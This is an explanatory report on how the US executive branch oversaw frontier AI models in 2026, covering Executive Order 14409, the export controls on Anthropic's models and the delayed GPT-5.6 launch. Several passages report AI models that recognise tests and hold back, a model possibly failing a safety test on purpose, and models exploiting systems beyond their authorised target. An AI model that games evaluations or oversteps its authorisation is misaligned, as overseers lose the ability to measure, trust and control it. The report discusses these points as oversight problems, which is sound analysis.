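# Is a US administration's way of governing suited to the long-term oversight of advanced AI?

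## What does the question mean, and who in the US government oversees advanced AI?

In the United States, overseeing advanced AI is mostly the job of the executive branch, meaning the president, the White House staff, and the departments and agencies under them. Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, so a lot depends on how a particular president likes to work. One concrete way to judge whether that way of working suits the job is to ask who in Washington decides what happens when a company builds a model that could help attack computer networks, and whether the same process will exist in three years.

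Washington faced this case in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that, by the company's account, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026), a Washington think tank's analysis, describes agencies scrambling to get access to the model while the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting. By midsummer, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the White House chief of staff all had some part in the government's response to such models. The three-year period extends past the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, so a later administration will run whatever process exists in December 2029.

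### Style, ideology and competence

An administration's governance style is its habits in making decisions: who decides, what instrument they use, how disputes are settled, and whether anyone records the reasons. Outsiders can check each of these without guessing at a president's motives, and there is an example of each from the summer of 2026.

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and they are covered if their cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. The order is accompanied by a voluntary framework for companies. The White House had scheduled a signing ceremony for May 21 but called it off at the last minute, which CSIS attributes to doubts among the president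 and senior advisers and to opposition from technology executives. The final text gives the government 30 days of early access to a model, down from 90 in a leaked draft. The White House finished its testing framework in August and kept it private. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plan to publish it, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers.

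An administration's style of governing is separate from its ideology, meaning how much regulation it wants. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, traces the Trump administration's move from a largely hands-off policy in 2025 to a more cautious one in June 2026. Each policy relied mainly on a presidential directive. President Biden, who wanted more federal oversight than Trump did in 2025, also relied on an executive order.

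Governing style has more to do with whether somebody else could later follow the same steps than with competence. A president may decide well by phone, and an agency may spend two years on a rule and still get it wrong.

The question applies to any US administration. The second Trump administration is the main case because it is now dealing with the strongest models. The Biden administration is the natural comparison because it had different aims and some of the same tools.

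### What a president can use, and who can undo it

The choice of instrument bears most directly on the three-year part of the question. From most to least durable, the main ones are these:

1. A statute is a law that Congress has passed. Congress can change or repeal it, with the president's signature or with enough votes to override a veto, and a court can strike it down. Either route usually takes years.
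2. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency writes under powers from a statute. The agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments first. To undo the rule it must generally go through the same process again, as Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from the university's environmental and energy law program, explains. That commonly takes a year or more. Congress has other routes, and Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* lists them: an ordinary law, a fast-track repeal under the Congressional Review Act, or a ban on spending money to carry out the rule.
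3. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A later president can generally revoke it alone, in a day, according to Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated, and courts can review orders.
4. Guidance is a document in which an agency explains how it reads the law or how it plans to use its powers. A new administration can usually withdraw guidance without asking for public comment, as Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* notes, so a new agency head could do it within days.
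5. A contract binds the government and one supplier, usually for a fixed term. Either side can decline to renew, and the government can sometimes leave early. Klare describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that lets it end contracts with AI suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy.
6. A voluntary agreement is a promise with no legal penalty behind it, and either side can walk away at any time. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, belongs here. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling it "nonbinding".
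7. A phone call, or a request in a meeting, leaves the least behind. The official who made it can reverse it the same afternoon, and a successor may never learn that it happened.

The middle of this ranking is approximate. For example, a large five-year contract may well outlast a guidance document that nobody in the next administration likes.

Informal requests can also change a company's plans quickly. On June 26, 2026, the AI company OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. By July 8, twelve days later, the administration had cleared a broad launch. An agency would need far longer than that to take comments on a rule. Both dates come from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from a liberal think tank.

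A policy's legal durability can differ from its practical durability. Agencies have found ways to weaken rules immediately, for example by extending compliance deadlines, and Harvard EELP's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that the practical effects may arrive before a court can rule on whether the method was lawful.

Second, a durable statute doesn't guarantee a durable policy, because officials can use it to make short-lived decisions. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used decades-old regulations to place two Anthropic models under export controls, which restrict sending technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days before they came back.

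The weaker instruments are also faster to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* notes that a president who signs an order can act without waiting for Congress to pass a law or for an agency to finish a rule. That speed can be useful when the technology changes within months.

### The bodies involved

No single agency is in charge of overseeing advanced AI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), divides the work among several departments, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains which department leads each part.

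In the White House, the president signs the orders and can overrule everyone below him. Chief of staff Susie Wiles, science adviser Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, who works on cybersecurity policy across the government, have consulting roles on the strongest models. The Office of Management and Budget handles the budget. Since October 2026, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also led a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

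The Commerce Department has two relevant offices. One, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models for national security risks before release, under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* describes the renaming as part of a shift in mission toward standards, security and competitiveness.

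Commerce's other office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs export controls. Under Biden, it issued a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and closed AI models. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* criticized the scheme as slowing innovation.

The Treasury, a less obvious participant, leads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. CSIS thinks the Treasury's role reflects concern for the financial sector and Bessent's personal involvement. It worries that the offices with more cyber expertise have only consulting roles.

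The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency, leads classified testing of what models can do in cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and can issue binding directives to other civilian agencies. It is also responsible for getting defensive tools to organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

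The Pentagon has influence over advanced AI as a buyer. Its legal name is still the Department of Defense, though the administration calls it the Department of War. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that its Claude models not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label that essentially bars it from federal contracts.

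Congress passes laws, approves funding and can hold hearings. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, although older laws such as the Defense Production Act might cover part of it. One 2026 proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would introduce independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

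The courts decide whether the executive has stayed within the Constitution and statutes, but only when somebody sues. They can do little to enforce Executive Order 14409 itself because, like most executive orders, it contains a clause denying anyone a legally enforceable right against the government. A company therefore could not win a case just by showing that officials had ignored the order's procedures.

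### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order keeps the definition of AI already in federal law, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. This definition would cover a spam filter. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, contrasts it with the industry's one-word "superintelligence", which typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

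The naming order also shows how legal instruments rank. Trump changed the executive branch's vocabulary by signing it, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts kept the old term, and he needs Congress for a new legal definition. The science adviser got 60 days to draft one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that from 2027 Congress would not adopt the new name for AI in general. Even the executive branch uses the new term inconsistently. In December, Giella found both terms on the same State Department page.

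### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

Most dates for the Trump orders come from the White House's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Dates for the mid-2026 disputes come mainly from CSIS and the Center for American Progress.

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump takes office and revokes the Biden order.
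- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- July 23, 2025: Trump announces America's AI Action Plan and signs three related orders.
- November 24, 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
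- February 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out over limits on military use of Claude.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI join CAISI's early-access testing, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.
- May 21, 2026: The White House calls off the signing of its AI security order.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs a revised version, Executive Order 14409.
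- June 5, 2026: Trump signs a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- June 26, 2026: OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- July 8, 2026: News breaks that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad launch.
- Mid-July 2026: The White House launches the cybersecurity clearinghouse, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).
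- August 2026: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework and does not publish it.
- September 29, 2026: Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" naming order, and six companies sign the Accord.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- December 3, 2026: The task force and the companies set deadlines under the Accord, the first of them for hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

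## What does overseeing advanced AI demand of a government?

Advanced AI is hard to oversee mainly because its abilities can jump within months, its developers know more about it than officials do, some models behave differently when they recognize a test, and the risks continue after release.

### Why the technology is hard to oversee

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark illustrate how quickly AI can improve. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a grid, and players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a new OpenAI model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that let it reuse its earlier reasoning.

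The games are harmless, and a high score does not directly indicate danger. But the jump in scores took about six months, and an agency commonly needs a year or more to write a rule.

AI's hacking skills have also improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The tasks would become about three times longer in a year at the older rate, and about six times longer at the newer one.

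Officials often learn about such jumps from the companies. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had defined the level and run the evaluations itself. In April, Anthropic alone decided not to release Mythos widely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have demanded this decision, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing it widely.

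Officials may know even less about models that a company uses only internally, because labs don't always disclose what those models can do. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes that the president survey the labs every quarter under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which the technology changes rapidly, evidence about new risks emerges slowly, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves.

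Even full access to a model might not be enough to evaluate it reliably. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, relays findings that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior, and argues that access to a model's internal parameters and training logs doesn't solve this. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know that it has the skill, but they learn less if it fails or behaves impeccably, because it might have recognized the test and held back.

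Finally, the risk continues after launch. Even a restricted launch can fail to keep people out. Within weeks of Anthropic's decision on Mythos, Just Security noted reports that unauthorized users had gained access. Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download the trained parameters and nobody can recall them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarizes an AISI analysis, which found that open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Their safeguards are also easy to bypass. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If the gap holds, a dangerous ability that a government finds in a closed model in June could be available in a downloadable model by around the end of the year.

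### Five tests

John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute after the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models, concluded that Washington could not reliably measure the risk, had not settled how to respond to it, and lacked an institution designed for either job. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, also asks for monitoring after release and for clear lines of authority. His complaint and the features of the technology suggest five questions to ask about any administration:

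1. Can the government measure the risk?
2. Does it decide by a known process?
3. Can it act in time?
4. Does it follow up after release?
5. Does it learn from incidents?

Measuring the risk takes constant work because new models can solve tests that earlier ones failed. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, broke in on all 12 runs, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to hold for much longer (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. Still, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it evidence of a rapid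 advance since April.

Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard setup than under another, so an official who saw only the standard result would have underrated the model. A score can be too high if the model has trained on similar material. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its older tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their color codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. Ability also differs from inclination, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that completing a task reveals little about when a system would attempt it. A government therefore needs people who can design new tests and question how current ones are set up.

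A process is known if a company can tell beforehand who will decide, what evidence counts and how to object. Some details can stay secret. A hacking test may have to be classified, for example, but the official who rules on the result can still be named. Bailey suggests a "response ladder", which links each level of severity to an action officials have chosen in advance. The severity scores could come from a draft system, modeled on how security experts rate software flaws, that Anthropic has proposed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

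Acting in time depends mostly on preparation. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before OpenAI launched it. Four days were enough because the test network already existed and AISI had a pre-release version of the model. Too much caution can also make a government too slow, for instance if it takes months to clear a harmless model.

Follow-up means retesting a model after major updates, watching for misuse, and checking whether open models have gained abilities that officials first saw in closed ones.

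OpenAI gives a small example of learning from an incident. After AI models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. A government would have to collect such incidents from every lab and check that the others had fixed the same fault. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) told labs in October to report incidents, which would provide the information needed to begin this work.

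Oversight also has to be sustained, meaning that a government keeps passing all five tests for years and through changes of staff and president. It has to be coordinated too, meaning that agencies share what they know and don't contradict one another.

| Test | What "sustained" adds | What "coordinated" adds |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the risk | Testers replace each test as models outgrow it | Cyber and biological findings on the same model reach the same decision-maker |
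| Decide by a known process | The process outlives the officials who set it up | A company that one agency has cleared doesn't get a surprise order from another |
| Act in time | Staff, computers and access agreements are ready before a case arises | Agencies know who leads before the clock starts |
| Follow up after release | Somebody still watches a model years after its launch | An agency that hears of misuse tells the office that tested the model |
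| Learn from incidents | Records survive when staff leave | A lesson from one company reaches the other companies and agencies |

The five tests assess whether a government can oversee advanced AI, not whether it does so fairly. Rost's framework covers fairness with criteria such as legitimacy and "non-domination", which requires that people affected by a decision can challenge it.

### Why companies care how long a policy lasts

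Governments also need companies to spend money on safety, and a company deciding whether to do so will want to know how long the government's policy will last. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever made it.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company could build a secure testing facility for 4 units of money. The facility returns 1 unit in each year that a government policy lasts, perhaps because labs with such a facility get their models cleared faster. The policy is certain to last for the first year, and after that it survives each further year with probability *p*. To collect the second year's unit, the policy has to survive once, which has probability *p*. To collect the third year's unit it has to survive twice, which has probability *p*², and so on. The expected return is therefore:

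1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9, the expected return is 10 units, and the investment pays. At *p* = 0.5, it is 2 units, and the company would expect to lose money. The break-even point is *p* = 0.75. The facility is equally useful in each case while the policy lasts.

Real companies also prefer money now to money later, which makes them harder to persuade. If each year's return is worth 10% less to the company than the previous year's, the break-even point rises to about 0.83. The risk of losing an executive order is also highest when the presidency changes hands. A company that expected an order to lapse in January 2029 would, in December 2026, count on only about 2 units, however firmly the current president supported the policy.

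The same calculation applies to a promise to leave companies alone. A lab that invests expecting light regulation can lose its money if the policy changes.

A government can also make a promise that it later has reason to break. One example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It could announce that it won't build dams to protect any houses there. But once people have built houses, protecting them makes sense, and people who foresee this will build anyway.

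Something similar could happen in AI if a government promised not to penalize companies that report dangerous abilities in their own models. A report would give officials a strong reason to restrict the model, and a company that expected this might not look very hard for dangerous abilities.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should bind themselves to rules. They suggested, for example, that new economic rules take effect only after a two-year delay so that officials couldn't change course on impulse, but two years is a very long time in frontier AI.

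### The case against fixed rules

Scott Kupor, by contrast, is wary of rigid legislation. He is a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. He is also one of the four officials Trump chose to lead the SI Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), he argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. He said the worst approach would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it that has unintended consequences.

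Kupor and other officials do favor some oversight, through outside audits and direct reporting to company boards. They think these carry consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight, presumably because directors who ignore a serious written warning risk lawsuits. Kupor also suggested that the task force, which has 120 days, might recommend dividing AI regulation among agencies.

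Others have argued that regulating too early can be worse than regulating late. In an interview with Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball says that regulation creates path dependency, so premature rules could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", worries about delay. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he puts the US lead over China at only six to nine months and warns against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

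Events in 2026 strongly support Kupor's argument. If Congress had passed a rule in March requiring extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-3, it would have applied by September, though lawmakers might have thought they were planning for the distant future. California had a related dispute over SB 1047, an AI safety bill that its governor vetoed. Just Security recounts that critics said the bill was wrong to use computing power as a stand-in for risk.

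Sacks's point about delay is stronger against an open-ended approval process than against a fixed waiting period. If every model waits 30 days while its developer trains the next one, each release comes a month late, but the delays don't accumulate. An approval process with no deadline could be much more disruptive, partly because nobody can plan around it.

### Stable process and stable content

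Kupor's argument is strongest against rules that write today's technology into law, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power. It is much weaker against a stable process that sets who decides, on what evidence, how quickly, and how a company can object. The steps of Bailey's response ladder could stay the same for years while testers revised the scoring every month. Executive Order 14409 partly works this way, since its threshold depends on classified tests and can presumably change without a new order.

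Some of a rule's content can also last if it names a harm instead of a technical measure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Just Security considers the threshold reasonable but objects that the law only requires companies to report their mitigations. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, so a person can worry about premature rules without opposing every AI law.

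Kupor's own alternative also depends on old rules. The main federal securities statutes date from 1933 and 1934, and they still work for companies whose products nobody could have imagined then, because they impose general duties such as not misleading investors. But their purpose is to protect investors, so a danger to hospitals matters under them mainly if it also threatens the company's value.

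The distinction between process and content has limits, because a process also includes assumptions about the technology that can become outdated. Pre-release testing, for example, assumes that the serious risks begin at release. If a lab uses its strongest models internally for months, testing that starts when the company plans a launch starts too late, and changing the threshold will not fix that. Testing also assumes that a model's behavior under observation shows how it will behave elsewhere. If models that recognize tests become common, officials may need different evidence, such as monitoring of real use, and perhaps a different agency to gather it. A government that had made its process very hard to change would struggle to correct either problem.

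Procedural choices can also decide whether a model is released. A model whose safety is uncertain stays off the market if the company has to show that it is safe, but is released if the government has to show that it is dangerous. A process led by a cyber agency will probably be better at catching hacking risks than biological ones.

A stable process also does not guarantee a return on the testing facility in the earlier example. If officials can move the threshold every month, the facility might become useless even though the process stays the same. Advance notice would help, because a company can plan around a threshold that changes with, say, 90 days' warning. Publishing the reasons for each change would also help companies guess where the threshold is likely to move next.

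A government is better prepared to replace its oversight process if it has already written down what triggers a review and who runs it. One trigger might be evidence that a model deliberately failed a safety test. Without such a plan, officials may have to choose between following a procedure they know is outdated and bypassing it informally.

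## How did the White House decide on the strongest models in 2026?

Between April and September 2026, the Trump administration created a process for reviewing new AI models and kept it secret. During that time, it also took two Anthropic models off the market and delayed one from OpenAI. Much of what the public knows about these decisions comes from unnamed officials, company statements and leaked documents, so some details may be wrong.

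### From Mythos to a cancelled ceremony

Anthropic made the first decision alone when it limited Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, to selected organizations in April. The White House reportedly objected to wider access later that spring, but the evidence for this is thin. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) also casts some doubt on it, because it described a request in late June as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

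Officials and advisers disagreed about how much Mythos mattered. David Sacks had stepped down as AI czar in March but was still vice chair of the president's council of science advisers. He suggested that Anthropic had a habit of raising false alarms about safety. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thought the whole industry would soon have models with similar hacking skills. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, recounts both positions in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* and thinks Michael was right.

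By early May, several plans were circulating. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. The White House cyber office was drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, went furthest, saying on television that companies should release such models only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026).

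On May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a call that Sacks made to Trump that morning, apparently without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's camp favored signing, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other populist-right figures had asked Trump for mandatory testing.

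Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the May draft and found two notable changes. The early-access period fell from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the commerce secretary gained a place in the consultations. Sacks dropped his opposition after the cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

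Sacks had a reasonable point about the 90-day review. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, cite an industry analyst's observation that companies had recently released six models within three months, so a review that long could have left officials with six models to test at once. But Sacks made his case privately to the president on the morning of the signing, after weeks of work on the draft, and the officials who favored the order apparently had no chance to answer him.

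### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In the text that the White House issued, the review of new models is in Section 3. It has four steps:

1. Agencies develop the classified tests and the threshold for covered frontier models.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
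4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Agencies had until August 1 to build all this. The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public launch, and the order sets no length for the stage in between. It also doesn't specify what officials may do if they find something dangerous. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before testing was finished, or before the government and the developer agreed on a fix; as the order is written, the developer could go ahead.

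The order also has a licensing clause, which was already in the draft that Sacks opposed. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the order does not rule out blocking a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the clause does not address export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them.

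A company that refuses to take part in the review can still have its model labeled a "covered frontier model." The NSA has to assess models' hacking abilities whether or not their developers take part, and it may or may not tell developers the results. Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

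### The order against Anthropic

In early June, while agencies were still designing the review, Anthropic released Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, a version of the same model with strict safeguards for the general public. Within days Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the administration that it had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the warning to Bessent. The fullest account of what followed is Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which relies heavily on one unnamed US official.

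On June 12, at Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls. The letter, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, barred foreign nationals from both models "whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Amodei called back that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

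If that account is accurate, the Commerce Department used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans as well. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because a company can't tell from a ban on foreign users which technical fault it has to fix or how good the fix has to be.

Officials had Amazon's warning and, according to Axios' source, the results of their own tests, but they published neither. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, and Bailey noted that less capable models that had been public since October 2025 had it too.

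The order may still have been justified. A flaw in a model's safeguards is more dangerous when the model is better at hacking, so officials could reasonably treat the same flaw as urgent in Fable and tolerable in an older model. But to make that argument, they would need to compare Fable with its strongest rivals. Sacks had argued weeks earlier that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already widely available, was about as capable as Mythos. The government never published a comparison.

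Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, at first to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, found the changes inadequate and asked for more. Agency heads then approved the fixes one after another. In the last week of June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to the German broadcaster DW. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 30 letter telling Anthropic that a license was "no longer required". Fable returned worldwide the next day.

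Anthropic made promises in return, which Lutnick listed. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes his list. The company would look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The commitment on future models goes far beyond one jailbreak. Trump had signed a clause on June 2 disclaiming any licensing requirement, yet four weeks later Anthropic had agreed to involve the government in its coming releases. Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". He also notes that Anthropic was vague about what it had changed technically.

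### A softer request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's engineers were in Washington, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. They used no legal instrument. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

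OpenAI complied. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In public he welcomed extensive safety testing but, as the security news site teiss reported, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The public launch followed on July 9. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but Smillie (2026) reported that he gave no details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two-week delay made the model safer or only reassured officials.

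OpenAI had been briefing the government about GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic order, which may explain the gentler treatment. GPT-5.6 was also not yet on the market, so officials could ask for a delay instead of a withdrawal. But OpenAI could not see Anthropic's negotiations, so it was holding daily technical talks about a similar model without knowing which fixes had satisfied the government.

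### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials showed the finished text only to invited companies. Trump's order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said that just because documents are unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

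Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, where only some employees can access them and their access is logged. Several officials share the review, rather than a single office. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, so the government may learn little about what a lab is using internally months before a launch.

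The framework leaves out open-weight models, although they trail closed models by only a few months in hacking ability. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

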